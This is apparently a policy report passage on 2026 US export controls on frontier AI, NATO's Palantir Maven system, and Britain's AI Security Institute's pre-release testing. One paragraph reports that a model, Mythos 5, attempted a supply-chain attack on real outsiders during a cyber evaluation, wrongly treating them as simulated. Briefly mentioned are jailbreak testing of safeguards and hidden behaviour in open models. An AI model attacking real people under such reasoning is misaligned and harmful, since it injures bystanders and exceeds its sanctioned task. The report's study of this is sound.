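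In *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, Bergen and Nussbaum report that France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said France could not rely on "the goodwill of certain partners". President Emmanuel Macron warned American labs that France would not buy their models if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access at the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Évian.

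Macron used the summit to look for a way around the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks among leaders and technology executives about supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European governments lobbied to be included as partners. Nine days later, Lutnick approved his first list, which contained only American organisations.

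*The Anthropic episode*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes the idea that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. It argues that officials were attempting a safety measure with the only legal tool immediately available, and that Americans lost the models as completely as the French or the Japanese. This argument is persuasive for the first two weeks, but less so for the days after 26 June, when American companies had Mythos 5 and allied cyber agencies did not.

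The US government may have imposed the controls because of particular partners. Semafor reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was the concern, ending that company's access would have addressed it with far less disruption to everyone else.

### US policy before and after the order

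A year earlier, the Trump administration had moved to drop export controls on frontier models. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing it. The withdrawal left BIS without a published category for frontier models, which helps explain why it had to use a private letter in June 2026.

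In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps promote and finance the ones it selects. The administration wants other countries to build on American technology before they turn to Chinese suppliers.

The department responsible for promoting American models abroad therefore also cut off foreign access to them. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), by a former acting commerce secretary, compares the effect to that of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance, which drove foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology. Distrust lasted for years after Washington changed its surveillance rules, so a quick reversal of the export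 controls may not repair the damage either.

Trump had also signed an executive order on testing frontier models on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model".
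2. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
3. The lab can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The lab and the government choose together which partners get it early.

The administration had reportedly wanted 90 days but accepted 30 after lobbying. The order also states that its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licensing system. Lutnick's decision to require a licence ten days later was hard to reconcile with that provision, though it was not strictly a breach because he relied on a different law.

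Anthropic released Fable 5 before the new process existed, but it had already let officials test the model. CAISI has agreements with labs to evaluate their models before release, and Anthropic says it has worked with the government this way for nearly two years. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI can report its findings but has no licensing power. BIS made the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models, and it did not publish a standard for that decision.

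OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction without receiving an export-control order. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" before a wider release. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. After the export controls on Anthropic, a lab would have found it hard to treat such a request as optional.

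The White House completed the voluntary framework on 3 August, roughly on schedule. It did not disclose the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were also agreeing secret safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers had attacked the "ad-hoc" strategy. Allies therefore cannot find out from public sources what would trigger another restriction, or whether the framework protects their agencies.

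### Case-by-case power or fixed rules

One argument for deciding model by model is that a normal regulation can take many months, while the skills of frontier models change in weeks. A threshold based on Mythos Preview in April would have looked out of date by October, when anyone could buy a model that did better on at least one set of attack tasks. Officials may also have classified evidence that they can't put in a public rule.

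Case-by-case decisions can also burden labs less than a general licensing system. Sacks opposed such a system because he thought it would favour the biggest labs, which can best afford to comply. Lutnick withdrew his drastic order after 18 days, and a permanent licensing office might have delayed every release for longer.

Critics reply that nobody can plan around a power with no stated criteria. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had used, whether he had judged other models by the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A published rule would largely have answered these questions in advance.

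The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests officials weren't simply punishing Anthropic, but OpenAI was able to negotiate a preview instead of facing a shutdown. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, also saw an inconsistency in the bureau stopping Fable 5 from reaching allies while having a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

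Export control is also a poor tool for this danger because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Norwegian hospital's security team lost access. Chatham House adds that blocking foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need in a crisis.

A fixed rule could still leave room for emergencies. Congress could let officials suspend a model at once but require them to give the lab their reasons, apply the same test to comparable models and renew the order after two or three weeks if they want to keep it in force. That would have allowed the intervention on 12 June and forced the government to defend it by the end of the month. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and Rozenshtein and Kerry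 both want Congress to act.

BIS could take a first step without Congress. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that concern it. Every lab would then face the same threshold, although this would not settle whether remote access is an export.

Predictable rules matter more to allies than lenient ones. A government can plan around always receiving new models three months late, but not around restrictions imposed by a letter on a Friday evening. In the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access with the US government rather than rely on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic would have been little help in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it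 had promised its customers. A guarantee between governments would be harder to break quietly, but a future administration could still break it, so Woodward and Rogoyski also advise allies to run frontier AI on their own soil.

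## NATO: AI on shared alliance networks

NATO has almost no forces of its own. Its 32 members lend it troops, aircraft and ships for exercises and operations, and permanent multinational headquarters plan and command these. The members pay jointly for the networks those headquarters use, and the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs them. A government can keep a supplier it distrusts out of its own army, but its officers at a NATO headquarters will still work with whatever the alliance has bought.

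### National data on common networks

NCIA's *Annual Report 2025* describes a project to merge several Secret networks into one that serves 32 NATO locations, with completion planned for the end of 2027.

A country that shares intelligence on a NATO network can set conditions on who sees it and how they use it. For years, enforcing these conditions depended largely on staff remembering which emails not to forward. NATO's version of Maven, the US command software, enforces some of them in code. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Task Force Maven, gives an example in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a country supplies a satellite image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the file keeps the image out of the targeting screens, so an officer can't use it there by mistake.

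Two NATO standards help such tags work across borders. One sets the label's format, and the other binds the label to the file so that they travel together. Colonel Arnel David, the director of NATO's Maven, says the system complies with both (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

Language models make this harder, because a summary is a new document that needs its own label. Suppose a model summarises ten reports on a Russian brigade, one of which only five countries may read. If the summary gets the strictest label of its sources, the other 27 members can't read it. If the system leaves out the restricted report for readers without access, two officers may ask the same question and get different answers. Dropping the label would expose the restricted information. Lubecke accepts that running language models over large collections without such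 controls puts national data at risk. NATO does not seem to have published its rules for labelling what a model writes.

### The 2025 purchase

NCIA completed the purchase of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says this took six months from setting out the requirement, making it one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. It was fast partly because no other company could bid. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that the allies agreed to buy from a single source, and that SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, described Maven as already "active and proven" in nine member countries. That is a fair reason to trust the product, but without rival bids NATO had little to judge the price against.

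NATO has not disclosed the price of its Maven system from Palantir. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) puts it at €480 million, but that figure may come from a different contract. The US Army awarded Palantir a separate Maven contract worth $480 million in 2024, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

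The system serves Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its military operations. In less than a year David's team of eight connected 15 existing systems to it, and staff built about 50 applications on top. Lubecke describes combining data from NATO's targeting, intelligence and operations-centre software. The platform also includes products from French, German, Finnish and British companies. In July 2026 NATO DIANA (2026), the alliance's accelerator for defence start-ups, chose ten more firms to develop tools based on Maven. NATO uses the system to track Russian troops, according to a report in The Times relayed by 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026).

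On 26 June 2026 Bart van Miert, NCIA's acting chief operating officer, wrote to SHAPE's vice chief of staff, the French general Ludovic Pinon de Quincy. He confirmed that Maven had reached full technical operational capability and met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) dates the milestone to 22 June, about a month later than NCIA had planned. NATO's security board separately approved the system for the alliance's classified network.

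According to the letter, the buying agency delivered what the headquarters had ordered, but the letter is not evidence that commanders now make better decisions. NCIA had planned for just over 1,000 users. David later told SIGNAL Media there were more than 10,000, but did not say how many use the system regularly.

### What the exercises have shown

Staff used Maven in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2025 within three weeks of getting it, and again later that year in Steadfast Duel. At Steadfast Deterrence 2026, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested how well the system automated "scripting and opposition forces responses", meaning writing the exercise's storyline and the enemy's moves. This automation saves the organisers work, but the test provides little evidence of whether Maven identifies targets correctly.

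NATO's annual trial of whether different countries' systems can work together could have been a harder test of Maven in 2025. But an official told Rozouvan beforehand that, for technical reasons, Maven would only be demonstrated there, not officially tested alongside the other systems. NATO has apparently published no error rates for its version of Maven, and no comparison with a headquarters working without it.

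One exercise did produce a score, though it did not involve Maven. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that NATO teams narrowly beat Ukrainian teams, successfully defending critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German military's digitalisation centre, thought the Ukrainians were more creative, worked faster and had stronger AI skills. Three scenarios are too few to rank the teams, but her judgement suggests that NATO's staff may need practice at least as much as software.

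### Swapping the model, keeping the platform

SHAPE says that Maven can run any AI model, and gives those of France's Mistral and America's Meta as examples. It can do this because the model only writes the answers, while Maven finds the records and checks permissions. To change models, administrators install a new one and direct requests to it. They then have to test the applications again, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Security staff also have to approve the new model.

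Replacing Palantir would take far longer. Its platform relies on what the company calls an ontology, a shared description of the things in the data. The ontology records, for example, that a row in an intelligence database and a symbol on an operations map represent the same tank battalion. The connections, access rules and applications all depend on it. NATO owns the data and could move it to another company's product, but staff would have to rebuild much of the rest, and each new application adds to that work. Having a choice of models therefore makes NATO less dependent on Mistral or Meta, but does not reduce its dependence on Palantir.

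In October 2026 Ukraine reported new limits on its use of Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. Terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones. Elon Musk said the US military decides such limits, and President Trump said it was not his doing. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Palantir then tried to reassure Europeans that NATO's Maven has no "kill switch". Palantir executive Louis Mosley said neither the company nor the US government could turn it off. David makes a similar case, pointing out that the system runs on NATO's servers in its own data centre and that NATO controls every update.

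This is convincing for a sudden shutdown. Installed software can keep running after the supplier ends its support, whereas a Starshield terminal is useless without satellites that SpaceX operates. But Washington could still order Palantir to stop sending security fixes, new versions and engineers, much as its June export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models. NATO's Maven would then keep running but slowly get worse. How long NATO could cope would depend on whether it has the source code and the right to let another firm change it. Fiona Bradley of Palantir told SIGNAL Media that the alliance owns the software, but the licence is not public.

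### OpenAI's talks and what followed

In March 2026, days after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering a contract with NATO. Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI was looking at deploying on all of NATO's classified networks. A spokeswoman then said he had misspoken and that the opportunity was for "unclassified networks" (Yim, 2026, *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says*). The correction matters because an assistant on an unclassified network can help with tasks like travel and press releases, but not with classified material such as war plans.

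NATO did become an OpenAI user. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published by OpenAI on 17 November, announced that the company was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models. Access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. This arrangement has a narrower purpose than a general assistant for NATO staff. Neither side seems to have published a contract or a price, or said whether the arrangement grew out of the March talks.

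NCIA still seems to be comparing suppliers. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said that measuring how much NATO uses the models would help it "evaluate competing solutions", as quoted by Zorz (2026) in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*. A monthly total of 300 billion tokens is about ten billion a day, or five times what the Pentagon reported for Maven on its top-secret network. This doesn't make NATO the heavier user in any useful sense, because a program that searches code for flaws may read the same files repeatedly, and "up to" suggests a peak month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the period.

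The published results come from European agencies, not from NATO's own networks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. A wider review used several labs' models to examine 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they had assessed. With the models' help, Poland's cyber emergency team found six flaws in a widely used router system, and the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks the team had seen. Researchers directed that work and checked the findings on real equipment.

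NATO has also begun training people on these tools. At the cyber exercise Crossed Swords, participants built AI agents in Daybreak and worked alongside them, with an emphasis on human oversight. The organisers do not appear to have released scores.

### Air command: a trial before the choice

NATO will test products from three companies before it chooses its next air command system. The software will help headquarters and member states share what their radars and aircraft detect, and coordinate the response. After a competition, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) signed contracts with two American companies, Anduril and Palantir, and with Athea of France on 7 July 2026, during the Ankara summit. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026), each company will install its product on NATO systems, and evaluators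 will test it against the requirements and in realistic scenarios. The companies will then submit final offers, and NATO will pick one.

The three trials let NATO compare products running on its own systems instead of relying on sales presentations, and each bidder has to set its final price knowing that two others are still competing. NATO had neither advantage when it bought Maven. It pays for three trials and waits longer for a working system, but these drawbacks seem modest for software it may keep for decades.

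But once NATO chooses a winner, it will depend on that company as it does on Palantir for Maven, unless the contract makes it easy to leave. NCIA says the platform will use open standards, which should make switching easier. Palantir may start with an advantage, because many of the evaluators' colleagues already use its software. If Palantir wins, it will supply both the alliance's general command software and its air command platform.

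### Commercial clouds

NATO's office work has moved to a commercial cloud. By the end of 2025 more than 11,000 people were using it, and NCIA had removed 87% of the local infrastructure that the cloud replaced. Going back would mean buying much of that equipment again. NCIA's report does not name the provider.

In November 2025 Google announced a different kind of agreement, a multimillion-dollar contract with NCIA to supply an "air-gapped" cloud for the centre in Poland where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of the war. The cloud runs on hardware with no connection to the public internet or to Google's own network, so Google can't cut it off remotely. NATO still needs the company for updates and spare parts, as it needs Palantir for Maven.

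NATO plans larger purchases. By 2030, NCIA intends to have a Secret network that runs across several clouds and is designed for AI. Browne said in November 2026 that NATO's leaders had agreed to set up a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" linking command centres with aircraft, ships and submarines, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026). Using several providers would make it harder for any one of them to exploit NATO's dependence, but if all of them were American, a single US government order could still apply to all of them.

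### American tools or European ones

David and Lubecke, both US Army officers, argue for a common American-made tool. Lubecke says NATO has spent a decade trying to connect national systems through agreed standards, with "incremental, really hard progress", while Maven's team reaches milestones in days or weeks. He also argues that soldiers from some hostile countries have more combat experience with autonomous weapons, and that the 32 allies can close the gap only if their data quickly reaches whoever needs it.

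General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French Army, asks whether allies should adopt Maven "blindly". He said European partners told him they had chosen it because there was no alternative (Rommen, 2026, *NATO drills*). France has developed its own system, Arcadia, with French companies including Mistral, and took it to a NATO trial in Poland in June 2026. Arcadia is less centralised than Maven and links command posts in a mesh, so that some can carry on if others lose their connection.

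Members have gone in different directions. The table draws partly on Desmarais (2026), in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements*.

| Member | Position on Palantir in its own forces or government, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poland | Signed a contract for Maven in November |
| Netherlands | Keeps Palantir for now and is working on a European replacement |
| Denmark | Has a seven-year deal but is looking for local software |
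| Germany | Its military says it will not contract with US companies for its database, and is considering European ones |
| France | Is testing Arcadia |
| Spain | Has a €16.5 million contract from 2023, with little public opposition |

Poland's contract with Palantir is worth $300 million and covers every branch of its military, according to *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026). Poland borders Russia and Ukraine, so a system that works now may matter more to it than independence in 2028.

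The Dutch government accepts much of both arguments. In the Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), state secretary Derk Boswijk told parliament that Palantir gives the armed forces a clear advantage over potential opponents. But he said the Netherlands should stop using it once the basics of a European system work, which he expects in mid-2028. Until then, Palantir staff may enter the network only if they have Dutch nationality and a security clearance. They can see information about the data, such as usage statistics, but not the data itself, which stays in a private cloud in the Netherlands.

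These rules work well against spying and leaks but less well against a cut in support, which only a replacement can solve. Even with a replacement, the Netherlands would still encounter Palantir at NATO. The Dutch politician Laurens Dassen recognised this in a July motion to end all use of the company within two years, noting that Maven lets different countries' weapon systems work together (*Motie van het lid Dassen*, 2026).

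German officials worry that Arcadia, a European product, would replace reliance on an American company with reliance on French ones, according to internal notes described in TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Germany is building its own platform, but officials accept in the notes that their platform will have to exchange data with Arcadia.

The argument for speed is strongest for NATO's shared headquarters, where staff from 32 countries need to look at the same map. It is a weaker reason for every army to buy the same product, because armies can use different software if the programs exchange data reliably. Reliable exchange depends on the standards that Lubecke finds so slow. France says it designed Arcadia to meet them, while Palantir said in June that Maven followed their principles and was moving towards full certification. A useful test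 would be to send a target report from Arcadia to Maven and back, then check that it still carried every national restriction.

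## Britain: early testing access and home-grown suppliers

NATO gets American AI once it is on sale, but Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release. This gives British officials time to prepare for what the models can do. The White House interrupted the institute's access in September 2026, even though few allies could expect better treatment than Britain, which belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and spends heavily on American defence software.

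### Testing by invitation

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and it now has more than 100 technical specialists. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

A lab normally lets the institute use an unreleased model on the lab's own servers and doesn't share the weights. Testers check whether the model can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or help with biological threats (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). They also try to get past its safeguards. Labs have sometimes supplied a version that rarely refuses, because testers can't tell what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed when the model refuses every request.

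No British law requires labs to do any of this. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, opened his October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, with the factory inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1833, giving it four inspectors for thousands of mills. He presented it as an early example of the state building the expertise to protect people from a new technology (Narayan, 2026). Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, but the institute needs a lab's agreement to test its models.

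Labs that invite the institute to test their models get help from specialists who can draw on the British state's knowledge of hostile hackers and weapons programmes. By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and its findings had led to changes before release, according to parliamentary information relayed by 凤凰网's *英国将加强网络防御，AI国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度* (2026). OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. A lab can also tell customers that a government has tested its model, although the institute does not certify models as safe.

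The state can compare labs that don't show each other their unreleased work. In December 2025 the institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023. Safeguards had improved too, and its testers now needed hours rather than minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of question. British cyber agencies also got their access to Mythos Preview through the institute.

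One of the institute's most useful findings came from an accident during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such attacks reach their victims through software or suppliers they trust. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model did this. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the targets as part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for doing so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other labs' models behaved similarly.

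A government that plans to let AI agents defend its networks needs to know about such behaviour, which a lab might dismiss as something a model does only in tests. The accident also shows that testing itself carries risks, because the institute's evaluation had left the model a way to reach outsiders.

The findings can reach the head of government quickly. On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. He read from the letter at a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*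 (2026).

### The September interruption

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model, Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

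Anthropic did not explain the decision at the time. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to the institute's July findings about Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced the new model, it said that only some US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and foreign partners.

A likelier reason, which Politico reported on 24 September, is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, "because they're American companies". The official said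 this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The American aim is reasonable for a model that is good at finding security flaws. If the model can break into a US government network, officials will want to repair the network before even a close ally tries the model. President Trump's June order already envisaged giving the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners got it. But if a lab releases a model as soon as the American review ends, British testers have no time to find problems that the Americans missed. The request was voluntary, but it was hard to refuse after the June export controls.

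Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said in September that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Koopman reported. That fits the standing policy the official described if American officials tested Astra first and left the institute enough time afterwards. Britain may therefore have been getting access after the United States for some time before Anthropic's decision made it obvious.

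It is also unclear which models the September request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, so by then the institute could have used them like any other customer. If it had not received them earlier, it had missed the chance to get problems fixed before launch.

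### What Britain got back

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that labs could again give the institute early access without defying the administration, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it published. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites The Telegraph as reporting that Narayan had lobbied privately and that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind, which the September reports had not mentioned. Butcher calls the original request an order that prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, whereas Politico had reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied.

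In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an official statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had worked with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

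The statement supports The Telegraph's report but does not quite confirm it. "Retain" suggests that Britain never lost access, and Narayan did not mention an American request or a reversal. Narayan named only Google's model, though the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan also did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1, whether American officials would still test new models first, or whether the White House had attached conditions. Diplomatic tact would explain the wording, since a minister who had just won a concession from the American government would have little reason to embarrass it.

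Britain still did better than in June, when it asked for an exemption from the export controls on Anthropic's models and did not get one. This time the White House reportedly gave way within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Close ties with the United States seem to have got Britain a hearing without giving it any right to the models.

Parliament could require labs to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. That would stop a lab from skipping the institute for convenience, but it would not overcome an American ban. A lab forced to choose between the two governments would probably obey Washington and sell in Britain later.

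### Memoranda with three labs

Britain has signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three main labs whose models the institute tests. These documents set out what the two sides hope to do together but are not legally binding.

| Lab | Date | Main subjects | Connection to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Using AI in public services | Work with the institute on AI capabilities and security risks |
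| OpenAI | July 2025 | Public services and AI infrastructure | Sharing technical information with the institute; exploring uses in defence and security |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Science, education and public services | Cyber resilience and work with the institute |

The AI Security Institute has signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Joint research is harder to interrupt than early access because much of it can use models that are already on sale.

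Under the memoranda, a lab could work with the British government without committing to a product, and ministers could announce a partnership without holding a competition. But the memoranda gave Britain nothing to enforce in September, because a lab that shared less than it had promised would not have broken a contract.

### Palantir and Google Cloud

The Ministry of Defence makes its large commitments to American companies through ordinary, binding procurement contracts. In December 2025 it awarded Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million, without a competition, to keep using and supporting the company's data software. An earlier three-year deal, from 2022, was worth £75 million. The software combines data for planning and live operations and can exchange it with allies, so Britain has much the same reasons to keep it as NATO has to keep Maven.

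Palantir and the ministry had also announced a broader partnership in September 2025. Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the ministry spoke of opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. Those figures are ambitions, so they can't be added to the value of the contract.

The Google Cloud contract, also announced in September 2025, is worth £400 million. It provides an air-gapped cloud in Britain for sensitive defence data and is meant to make sharing intelligence with the United States easier. As with the cloud it supplies to NATO, Google can't turn this one off over the internet, but the ministry will need Google for updates.

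Both contracts pay mainly for the machines that hold the data and the software that connects it, rather than for a frontier model. As at NATO, the machines and software are harder to replace than a model.

### Frontier AI for government departments

Britain also uses frontier models to look for flaws in its own software. Narayan told Parliament in October that two pilot projects had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. The government is now extending the programme, starting with the systems at highest risk.

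The average is about 75 vulnerabilities per department, but it is hard to tell from the total how much safer the departments are, because Narayan did not say how many of the flaws were serious or how many the departments' existing tools would have found. The accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, so some may not have been exploitable. Still, the departments can fix the flaws themselves, like the US agencies whose code CISA scans.

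Burnham said on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, The Straits Times reported. Neither of the October announcements names the models in the pilots. If the models came from American labs, as seems likely, an export order could interrupt the defence of British departments just when attackers had similar tools. The government is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute on a plan for incidents in which AI agents themselves cause serious harm.

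### The £180 million scheme

The government is responding to this dependence partly by becoming an early customer of British companies. On 2 December 2026 it announced the first two contracts under a £180 million research and development scheme for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can keep running whatever a foreign company or government decides. Companies develop a product for a particular public need, test it in real conditions and keep the intellectual property. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), both winners will do all their development work in Britain.

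Arondite, a defence software company with about 80 staff, won £3.1 million. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and the army's 16 Air Assault Brigade already use its platform, Cobalt, to coordinate missions. The new project, called Sovereign Harness, is meant to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. It should also help them run AI at the front, where a connection to a distant data centre may fail.

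Doubleword won £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure over 18 months. Researchers from University College London and Oxford founded the company, which specialises in running trained models cheaply and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. The government says Doubleword has already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer.

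| Supplier | Contract value | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | £400 million | Air-gapped cloud for defence |
| Palantir | About £240 million | Data software and support for three years |
| Arondite | £3.1 million | Software for swapping AI models |
| Doubleword | £2 million | Open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months |

The two British awards total £5.1 million, less than 1% of the £640 million in the two American contracts. The whole £180 million scheme, which also covers civilian projects, is 28% of that sum. The comparison is a little unfair, because developing a new tool costs much less than supplying a whole ministry, but it shows that the government has so far bought prototypes from British companies and large working systems from American ones.

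A prototype could still be useful, and £3.1 million is a low price for protection against losing access to a model. If Washington cut off Claude while a commando unit was using it through Cobalt to summarise patrol reports, a working version of Arondite's software would let staff send the same reports to another model they had already tested and approved. Without it, engineers might have to rebuild each tool that relied on Claude.

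The software needs another model to switch to, and the same order might also cover a second American model. Open-weight models running on British machines would keep working. Doubleword could in principle provide them, but the government has not said that the two projects will connect, or that Doubleword's service will handle classified material.

Switching would also mean using a weaker model for some work. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such a delay could matter a great deal to a team defending a network against an attacker with the newest model, though it hardly matters for summarising patrol reports. Both models are Chinese. Running them in Britain keeps the data away from their developers,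 but the armed forces would have to check them for hidden behaviour before trusting them, and might prefer a less capable model from an ally.

Neither contract replaces what the ministry buys from Palantir or Google. Cobalt might grow into a partial rival to Palantir's software, but switching to it would involve the same rebuilding NATO would face. Doubleword helps models run more efficiently, but it doesn't make the chips they run on, and Isambard-AI uses NVIDIA's. A British data centre can keep running on the chips it has, but an American restriction could stop it from expanding.

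Home-grown suppliers can't replace the institute's early access either. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, attackers can download it on the same day as the government. British testers can learn about a dangerous ability before attackers can use it only if a lab shows them the model before release and the US government allows the lab to do so.

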